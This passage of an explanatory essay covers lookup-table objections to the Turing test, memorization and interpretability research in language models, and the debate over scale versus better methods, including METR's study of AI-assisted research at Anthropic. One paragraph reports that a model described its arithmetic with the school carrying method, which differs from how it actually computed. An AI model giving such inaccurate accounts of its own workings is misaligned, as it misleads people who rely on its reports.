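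This reply defends the test against the full table, but it does not show that everything that passes must think, because a smaller machine might pass by using tricks. Block suggested combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program that has since fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators by itself. He pointed out that the machine would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble.

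McDermott would not allow an argument about lookup tables to rely on shortcuts that shrink the table. If the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," a pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer can merge them by storing the name once and inserting it into replies where needed. That saves an enormous amount of space, but the machine now does a little calculation. To reduce 10^18,000 conversations to something buildable, programmers would have to do the same for grammar, topics and facts about the world. By then they would have solved much of the problem of conversation, and nobody could just assume that the resulting program was as trivial as a table.

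### How long could a real table last?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the longest test that any physically possible table of stored answers could pass. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), he accepts that Shannon, McCarthy and Block are "right in principle", but aims to show that an interrogator could still rule out memorization in practice.

A machine might get through a few conversations by luck, or because its programmers had stored those particular ones. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber dealt with this by choosing conversations at random. Suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it will handle at least three quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. A machine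 that does well on a large enough sample can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of the rest. If it relies on memory, it must store replies for all of those, and their number doubles with every added character.

Shieber then estimated how large a table the universe could hold. He assumed that a bit needs a region at least about 10^-35 metres across, a length at which current physics breaks down. The accessible universe would then hold 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. Even at one bit per entry, a table that size would cover only about 665 characters, less than a minute of speech. With 10^1,200 bits, it would cover about 4,000 characters, or four minutes.

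A table that fills the universe would also be useless in conversation, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore limited the machine to a size that signals could cross during the test. This costs it surprisingly little. Doubling its radius multiplies the volume by eight, which is only enough for three more characters. His supporting calculations assume speech at 200 words a minute, or nearly 17 characters' worth of information a second:

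| Machine | Longest test | Characters covered |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in every smallest region | 27 seconds | 450 |
| Storage limited by surface area | 18 seconds | 300 |
| Radius of one mile, 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 94 |

The second row reflects a result from research on gravity, which suggests that the surface area of a region limits the information inside it. Block had replied to the problem of size by imagining that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that creatures as small as electrons could write the whole table in a space the size of a human head. According to Shieber, the limit applies however finely matter can be divided.

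Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarized the result as a test of "no more than a few seconds". That figure assumes an interrogator who talks fast without a break, but the length of the conversation in characters matters more than its length in seconds. In the online game "Human or Not?", each side typed only about 60 to 100 characters a minute. At that pace, the ball of memory with a radius of one mile would last about a minute, and the largest machine in the table might get through Turing's five minutes. Nobody could build that machine, and an interrogator could beat it by typing for a little longer.

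Shieber showed that no table of stored answers could pass a Turing test of reasonable length in this universe. He did not claim this proves that anything that passes is intelligent, because another argument against the test might still succeed.

### Who did the thinking?

McDermott asked where the machine's replies come from, a question Block had passed over quickly. Suppose actors write them. In the simplest case, one actor plays Aunt Bertha live, and the interrogator is obviously talking to a person. In the next case, a different actor records an answer in advance to each remark the interrogator might make next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The interrogator is still hearing from an actor, after a short delay. The actors could also prepare two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually the whole hour. McDermott saw no point at which the machine stops passing on the actors'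 thoughts, so he would disqualify it from the test just as he would disqualify a live actor.

He then described a way to make the table without actors. Suppose researchers one day write a program that models a person's mind well enough to talk for an hour. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its modeled beliefs, updates them and waits for the next remark. A second program could copy it once for each possible first remark. Because each copy's remark is already known, the second program can work out the reply in advance and store it. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour is filled.

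The resulting lookup table is a list of instructions of the form "if the conversation so far is this, type that". At the start, the model of Aunt Bertha might store in one place the fact that her husband is called Herb. By the end, that fact is no longer stored separately, and "Herb" appears in a vast number of stored replies. Software that speeds up ordinary programs makes the same kind of changes on a tiny scale. No step alters what the program would say, and McDermott could not find one at which it would stop being intelligent. He concluded that one cannot simply assume the table is unintelligent.

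The lack of a dividing line is weak evidence, though. A heap of sand differs from a few scattered grains, even if nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Making McDermott's table also means running the model through every possible conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, all that thinking happens while the table is being made, and the finished machine only plays back the results. Shannon and McCarthy would then be right about what the machine does during the game, even though its replies came from thought. Only a table that arose by accident would involve no thought, and McDermott allowed that such an accident is conceivable.

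### What remains of the objection

The objection still holds as a claim about the word "thinking". Block imagined a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns how he does it stops admiring his chess, although the moves are as good as before. People already consider the method when they judge intelligence, so Block was not inventing a new meaning of the word. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott points out that interrogators could catch the machine by comparing notes, because the same table governs every conversation.

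The objection does little to show that Turing's test would fail in practice, and it does not support the idea that storage alone could produce intelligence. Block wrote that the whole point of his machine was "to substitute memory for intelligence", but the memory required doubles with every character the interrogator types. A program that works out its replies from general rules does not need this growing store. In the 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding a size limit to the test, small enough that a machine could pass only if it had compressed its information about the world.

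### Do trained networks look answers up?

No language model can be a complete table. The 6.5 × 10^12 bits of LLaMA-3.1-405B, used as a table with one bit per entry, would cover only the interrogator's first 43 characters. But a model could rely on a partial table, storing common exchanges and making small changes to them.

Language models do memorize some of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models continued them word for word. By this measure, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training text. Larger models memorized more, and all the models were more likely to memorize passages that occurred many times.

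How a network handles the rest of its training text depends partly on how much it can store. Morris and colleagues found that networks began to learn general patterns once the text exceeded their capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. But networks can also learn general patterns when they have enough capacity to memorize their training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorized these and did badly on the others, but after much more training it got the others right too.

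Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the network's parameters that it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by combining the angles, much as someone adds hours on a clock face. The network had enough room for the memorized sums, but the training procedure penalized large parameters, which favoured the general method. As the network came to rely on that method, it lost the memorized answers. This is clear evidence that training can replace stored answers with a calculation, though only for one simple task in a tiny network.

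Stored answers are harder to distinguish from thinking in large models, because their training text may include the questions used to test them. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write more than a thousand new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to lose the most. Most of the leading models lost little or nothing. Recall had raised some models' scores, but it didn't account for most of their correct answers, because a model that had only memorized the old answers would have failed almost all the new problems.

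The most direct evidence comes from tracing how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore combined two facts instead of retrieving one stored answer, although the researchers also found a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

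The model added numbers using both calculation and a stored table. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path. Along another, it looked up the last digit, having stored the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000. The model also used the same stored digits in other settings, such as working out dates in a list where nobody had asked it to add. The team's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

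When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from text people wrote, separately from its own way of adding. An interrogator in the imitation game would have received a human-sounding answer that didn't show how the model had reached 95.

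## How much of the progress came from scale, and how much from better methods?

In 2025 OpenAI released a small language model called gpt-oss-20b. It took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but did much better on MMLU exam questions. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that methods became two to five times more efficient each year. Over roughly the same period, the compute used for the largest language models grew about 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

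Progress from scale fits the storage-capacity view, while progress from better methods fits Shannon's emphasis on organization and the Dartmouth proposal's complaint that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of existing machines.

### Counting a better method as saved computation

Researchers compare scale with better methods by measuring how much computation a better method saves. If a new method needs 100 units of training compute to reach a score that took 300 units a year earlier, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying a developer's actual compute by this gain gives its *effective compute*, the amount it would have needed for the same result with the old method.

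A typical calculation from 2024 has training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. The figure for compute is the middle of the range of four to five in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. The figure for efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Together they give:

4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold growth in effective compute a year

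The two factors multiply, so dividing the credit between them takes logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log 4.5 / log 13.5 ≈ 0.58

Compute therefore accounts for 58 per cent of the growth and methods for 42 per cent.

Both rates have since gone up. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth of training compute at 5-fold a year. Its best guess for methods, including the extra training that now follows the prediction of text, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has compute growing 5-fold, but gives only 2-fold to 6-fold for methods, from a study of 2024. With compute growing 5-fold, the division looks like this:

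| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

Compute contributes more to progress than better methods do if methods improve less than 5-fold a year, and less if they improve faster. Nobody knows the rate of improvement well enough to say which contributes more.

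One way to estimate the contribution of better methods is to pick a benchmark score and track how the least training compute used to reach it has changed over time. This can produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

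Ho and colleagues instead fitted one formula to 230 language models, 103 of them Transformers. The formula is a scaling law modified so that each parameter and each token of text can count for more each year. The rate of that increase measures the improvement in methods. They estimated it at about 3-fold a year, but a later calculation with more data gives a range from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Their formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, pointed out that some laboratories have better methods than others, which could distort the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author, has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

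### The best models and the cheapest ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between developers. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this formula:

log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder

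The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2, so a model that was right half the time would be right 69 per cent of the time. The release period covers methods the whole field shares, and the developer term covers a company's private techniques.

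Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the earliest models and the latest. This adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5, or about 0.69, in the formula, which doubles the odds. The compute used for the best model of each period rose nearly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 81 per cent of the two gains combined. Mertens and colleagues' breakdown, which also includes the developer's effect and an unexplained remainder, attributes 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88 per cent of the later one's. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so the 88 per cent figure relies on an estimate.

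Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and even within a company, a model near the top of the efficiency range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. So scale explains most of the difference between the best model of 2023 and the best of early 2025, but it cannot explain why newer models could match much larger, older ones.

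### Methods that work better at scale

None of this shows which changes in method produced the progress. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a small modern Transformer, then removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included the function each unit applies to the sum of its inputs and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than half.

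They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. Including published estimates for changes the team could not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, nearly 300 times as much.

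Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained larger networks. At an easy target for the loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a harder target it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and obtained:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of parameters and data) × 2.6 (all other changes) ≈ 3,400

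The Transformer and the better balance between model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both bring larger gains to developers with more compute.

A difference in scaling-law exponents is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an LSTM's avoidable loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.06, where *C* is training compute, and a Transformer's in proportion to *C*^−0.08. A Transformer then needs compute proportional to only *C*^0.75 to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. Its advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.25, so multiplying the LSTM's compute by 10,000 makes the advantage ten times larger.

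This makes it hard to divide the credit between scale and methods. Suppose that a Transformer on a small budget does as well as an LSTM with 8 times its compute, and that on a budget 10,000 times larger it does as well as an LSTM with 80 times its compute. A developer who moves from the small LSTM to the large Transformer increases effective compute 800,000-fold. If the developer changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 8 and the larger budget a factor of 100,000, so compute gets 85 per cent of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the developer enlarges the budget first, the budget contributes a factor of 10,000 and the design a factor of 80, so compute gets 68 per cent. Both orders produce the same model. Averaging the two shares would be a convention, because part of the gain comes from combining the new design with the larger budget.

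The measured rate of improvement also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its yearly improvement over them is zero. Much of what earlier studies recorded as a steady flow of inventions may have come from developers spending more on the Transformer, which was invented in 2017.

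Better methods helped people with small computers far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold for someone limited to 10^16 operations, which is less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the traditional rule for progress in computer chips, would give in ten years.

The estimated 352-fold gain is uncertain. The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the team extrapolated its LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the exponents would greatly change the estimate, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. A gain of 352-fold would mean that the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the improvement in methods, while Ho and colleagues had put its share at about 20 per cent. But they warned that their figure could be too low if the Transformer had made it easier to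 use large amounts of compute.

### Better designs or better text?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, are both Transformers. If methods had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient, but the differences between the two designs do not look large enough to explain such a gain. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the main improvement has been in the training data. Developers used to train on web pages as they found them, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written for training.

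For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because the loss on one collection of text can't be compared with the loss on another. For models trained with 10^19 operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, a 1.57-fold improvement each year, which is well short of the 44-fold total from multiplying the two separate gains.

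Patel and Han doubt that the same proportions hold for the largest models, because a large network has more spare capacity to absorb bad text than a small one. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made greater scale possible, not because they saved compute. Earlier designs tended to fail in long training runs or exhaust the computers' memory. Newer ones, like the Transformer before them, let developers use far more compute.

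Better data improves what goes into the store without requiring a larger store or a new design. It addresses the problem Turing described as not knowing what to write even with enough paper. It can also hide computation. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, may need only a few per cent of the large model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3 per cent of the compute. Researchers who count only the small model's training will record a gain of more than thirtyfold because they leave out the compute used to train the large model.

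### A modern chess program on an old computer

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because the game has not changed and anyone can limit a new program to the speed of an old machine. In 2020 the astronomer Michael Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, a program that relies on conventional search. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 91 per cent.

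The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware. Hippke limited it to the computation a home computer with a 300-megahertz Pentium II could have done in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its rating dropped to about 3,000, still well above Kasparov's rating of around 2,800. Hippke estimated that it would have equalled Kasparov on a 100-megahertz 486, a home computer from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer with special chips because nobody yet knew how to write a program as good as Stockfish.

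Hippke concluded that modern programs needed about a hundred times less computation than older ones. A comparison with Deep Blue gives a larger number. Moravec estimated that its chips did the work of 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), while a 486 at 100 megahertz can manage at most about 100 MIPS, so the saving is at least 30,000-fold. Here too the size of the gain depends on the starting point, and Deep Blue makes it look larger because its designers relied so heavily on speed.

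Faster hardware also made a large difference, adding about 400 points to the same program's rating between 1997 and 2020. But on this evidence, McCarthy was right that the computers of the 1990s were fast enough for world-class chess but lacked a good enough program.

The result does not necessarily hold for other methods. Hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks did less well on slow hardware, much as the Transformer loses most of its advantage when computing power is limited. Computing power also helped to produce Stockfish. Its developers test a change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old and new versions, and they keep the change if the new version wins. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program but would not have had the computing power to play the games that improved it.

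### More practice and longer thought

Since 2024, developers of language models have used computation in two further ways. In reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned from text attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This is close to Turing's teaching by reward and punishment, and just as slow, since a model may write thousands of words to get at most one bit of information. The other use is test-time computation, in which the model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

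Neither use needs more parameters. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 70 billion parameters does about 1.4 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 100 tokens. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working, it does a hundred times as many. The working takes up some temporary memory, but the model's permanent store stays the same size. Turing considered storage more important than speed, but here extra computation improves a machine whose permanent store is fixed.

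OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning" models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. On Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg separately estimate that the early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the computation in their original training.

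A researcher could credit this gain to either scale or better methods. Training a model to reason at length was a new idea, and it improved results without a larger network, but the model must do more computation on every question to get the improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer answers. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more computation at the time of answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. That reply concerns how long the expense will last, and it doesn't refute Ord's main point, since a model that thinks for longer still uses more computation than one that doesn't.

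Reasoning also seems to work only in models that are already large and well trained. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a correct solution unless the model sometimes finds one, and Millidge notes that language models had become good enough to find them. Epoch AI thinks such training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. The value of this training depends on scale, as the Transformer's does, so a formula that assigns every gain either to compute or to the date will divide the credit arbitrarily.

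### Cheaper answers

Progress can also be measured by falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics, but only 7- to 10-fold for puzzles based on games.

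Better hardware explains only a small part of this. Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves almost a ninefold yearly fall unexplained. Better methods probably explain a large part of that, including methods that let a small model do the work of a big one. But a price also depends on how much profit a company takes or how large a loss it accepts. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score had just been reached for the first time, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else offers.

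*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of yearly price falls that range from about 3-fold on one set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. These are all prices for running a model, so the estimates are not directly comparable with those for training.

### When AI improves the methods

By late 2026 AI systems were doing some of the research themselves, and the leading laboratories gave different accounts of how much this had helped. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the long-term trend, the company credited more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help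 in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its staff studied test scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and surveys of employees, and interviewed about fifteen people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building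 AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Progress at Anthropic, at least, got faster, and that result contradicts one expectation about reasoning models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had raised the possibility that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. If that progress came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning or test-time computation, it would slow down once developers could no longer increase them so quickly.

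The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may not represent research as a whole. Readers also can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

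The attribution to AI is open to a further objection, because METR's statement about compute concerns the computation used to train models. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. Doubling labour alone multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the extra researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Doubling compute as well makes progress twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong reason to buy them more computers. Counting this extra compute separately, he says, reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He adds that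 the result does not depend on this exact formula.

Anthropic has been buying more computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers serving customers and training models as well as research, so it does not show how much the researchers received.

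Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had already built a similar link into a forecast. They measured ability by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which had grown at a constant rate since 2019, as had compute. In their model, investment in compute also leads to better methods, so if the growth of compute slowed, the growth of ability would slow in proportion. But the model assumes that AI can't keep speeding up research without more compute, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. A direct test would hold a laboratory's research compute fixed while its AI assistants improved, but companies competing for the lead have little reason to try it.

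## Is an idea still missing?

Several well-known researchers think that neither larger models nor steady refinement of today's methods will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do all the intellectual work that people do. Like Shannon, who listed five differences between brains and computers, they look for things that brains do and current machines don't. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Rich Sutton, helped persuade the field that scale mattered.

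### What the critics think is missing

Sutskever helped to create AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that set off the rush to train neural networks on graphics processors. He later co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said companies had loved scaling as a low-risk investment, because more data and computation reliably gave a better model. But text is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

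Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming who both do very well, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks a language model is more like the first, because its developers collect every contest problem they can find and then make up more. He also suspects that developers design training tasks with published tests in mind, which would raise models' scores faster than their usefulness.

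Sutskever has ideas about what the missing principle is but won't describe them, because companies no longer discuss such things openly, so nobody outside SSI can judge them. He also said that human neurons might do more computation than people think, in which case part of what is missing would be computing capacity. According to The Decoder (2025), he added after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

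SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI made a deal with Nvidia in July 2026 that increases its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The deal fits what he had told Patel, though it looks like a reversal. He said then that researchers can show a new idea works on modest hardware, but need far more to build the best possible system with it. As examples of modest hardware, he cited AlexNet, which used two graphics processors, and the original Transformer paper, in which no experiment used more than 64. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product was close, and Gilad (2026) wrote in the newspaper's Hebrew edition that it was meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models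 and adapt to each user in real time.

Sutton objects that language models learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions. In September 2025 he told Patel that he wanted, in Turing's phrase, a machine that can learn from experience. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a talk a few months earlier in which he showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining its toys, as an example of producing new knowledge that no language model could match.

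Sutton has not changed his mind since. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, he called language models an amazing breakthrough but put fluent language at about "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He considers them both a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson", because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a limited stock of human text. With Javed, a former student, he has founded Oak Lab to build machines that never stop learning. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds of the same size. If so, no memory is large enough to prepare a machine for everything, and the machine has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

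Patel replied to Sutton in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that machines will have to learn from experience, but thought that imitating people first makes such learning easier. He compared imitation to the use of fossil fuels, which will run out but did not put civilization on a dead-end track. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors that learn from experience, as Sutton proposes. If he is right, an idea is still missing, but people may not have to find it themselves.

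Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks predicting text is the wrong task. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training machines mainly on video and other sensory data. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, so his machine would learn a summary of each scene that leaves out such detail and then predict the next summary. With such a model, it could work out the likely results of an action before taking it. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company to build these "world models".

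In talks since 2023 LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in a long answer. If each token has a chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model makes an average of one fatal mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models sometimes can, so their longer answers are often better, and the argument that errors accumulate with length has become much less convincing.

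Gary Marcus, a psychologist who taught at New York University, has made a similar case to Sutskever's since the 1990s. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits but still ended with 0, because its training examples had never had a 1 in that place. A person sees the rule at once. Marcus concluded that machines need explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he added that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding.

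Three years later, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that the newest models had improved partly because they could write and run computer programs, which work with the kind of symbols he had asked for. He has a point, and the 2026 mathematical programs that check their proofs in the language Lean also fit his description. But the models learned to use these tools through training, without anyone designing the combination by hand, which is closer to what one would have expected from Sutton's essay.

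Many other researchers agree with these four. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to Van der Weij, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, 67 per cent of them from universities and 19 per cent from companies. They chose which topics to answer on, and only 31 per cent answered the questions about robots, for example, so the 76 per cent may describe a group smaller than 475. The question covers all current approaches, not only language models. Someone who expects AGI soon from scale plus a few new methods could also have answered "unlikely". The respondents answered by early 2025, before most of the results that now bear on the question.

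The panel of 24 researchers behind the survey gave more specific reasons. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weak long-term planning and causal reasoning, no continuous learning, no organized memory of past episodes, and poor interaction with the real world. Some of these alleged deficits can now be measured.

### Learning from few examples

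Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to the *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). Meta trained LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed as human in Jones and Bergen's experiment, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as much language.

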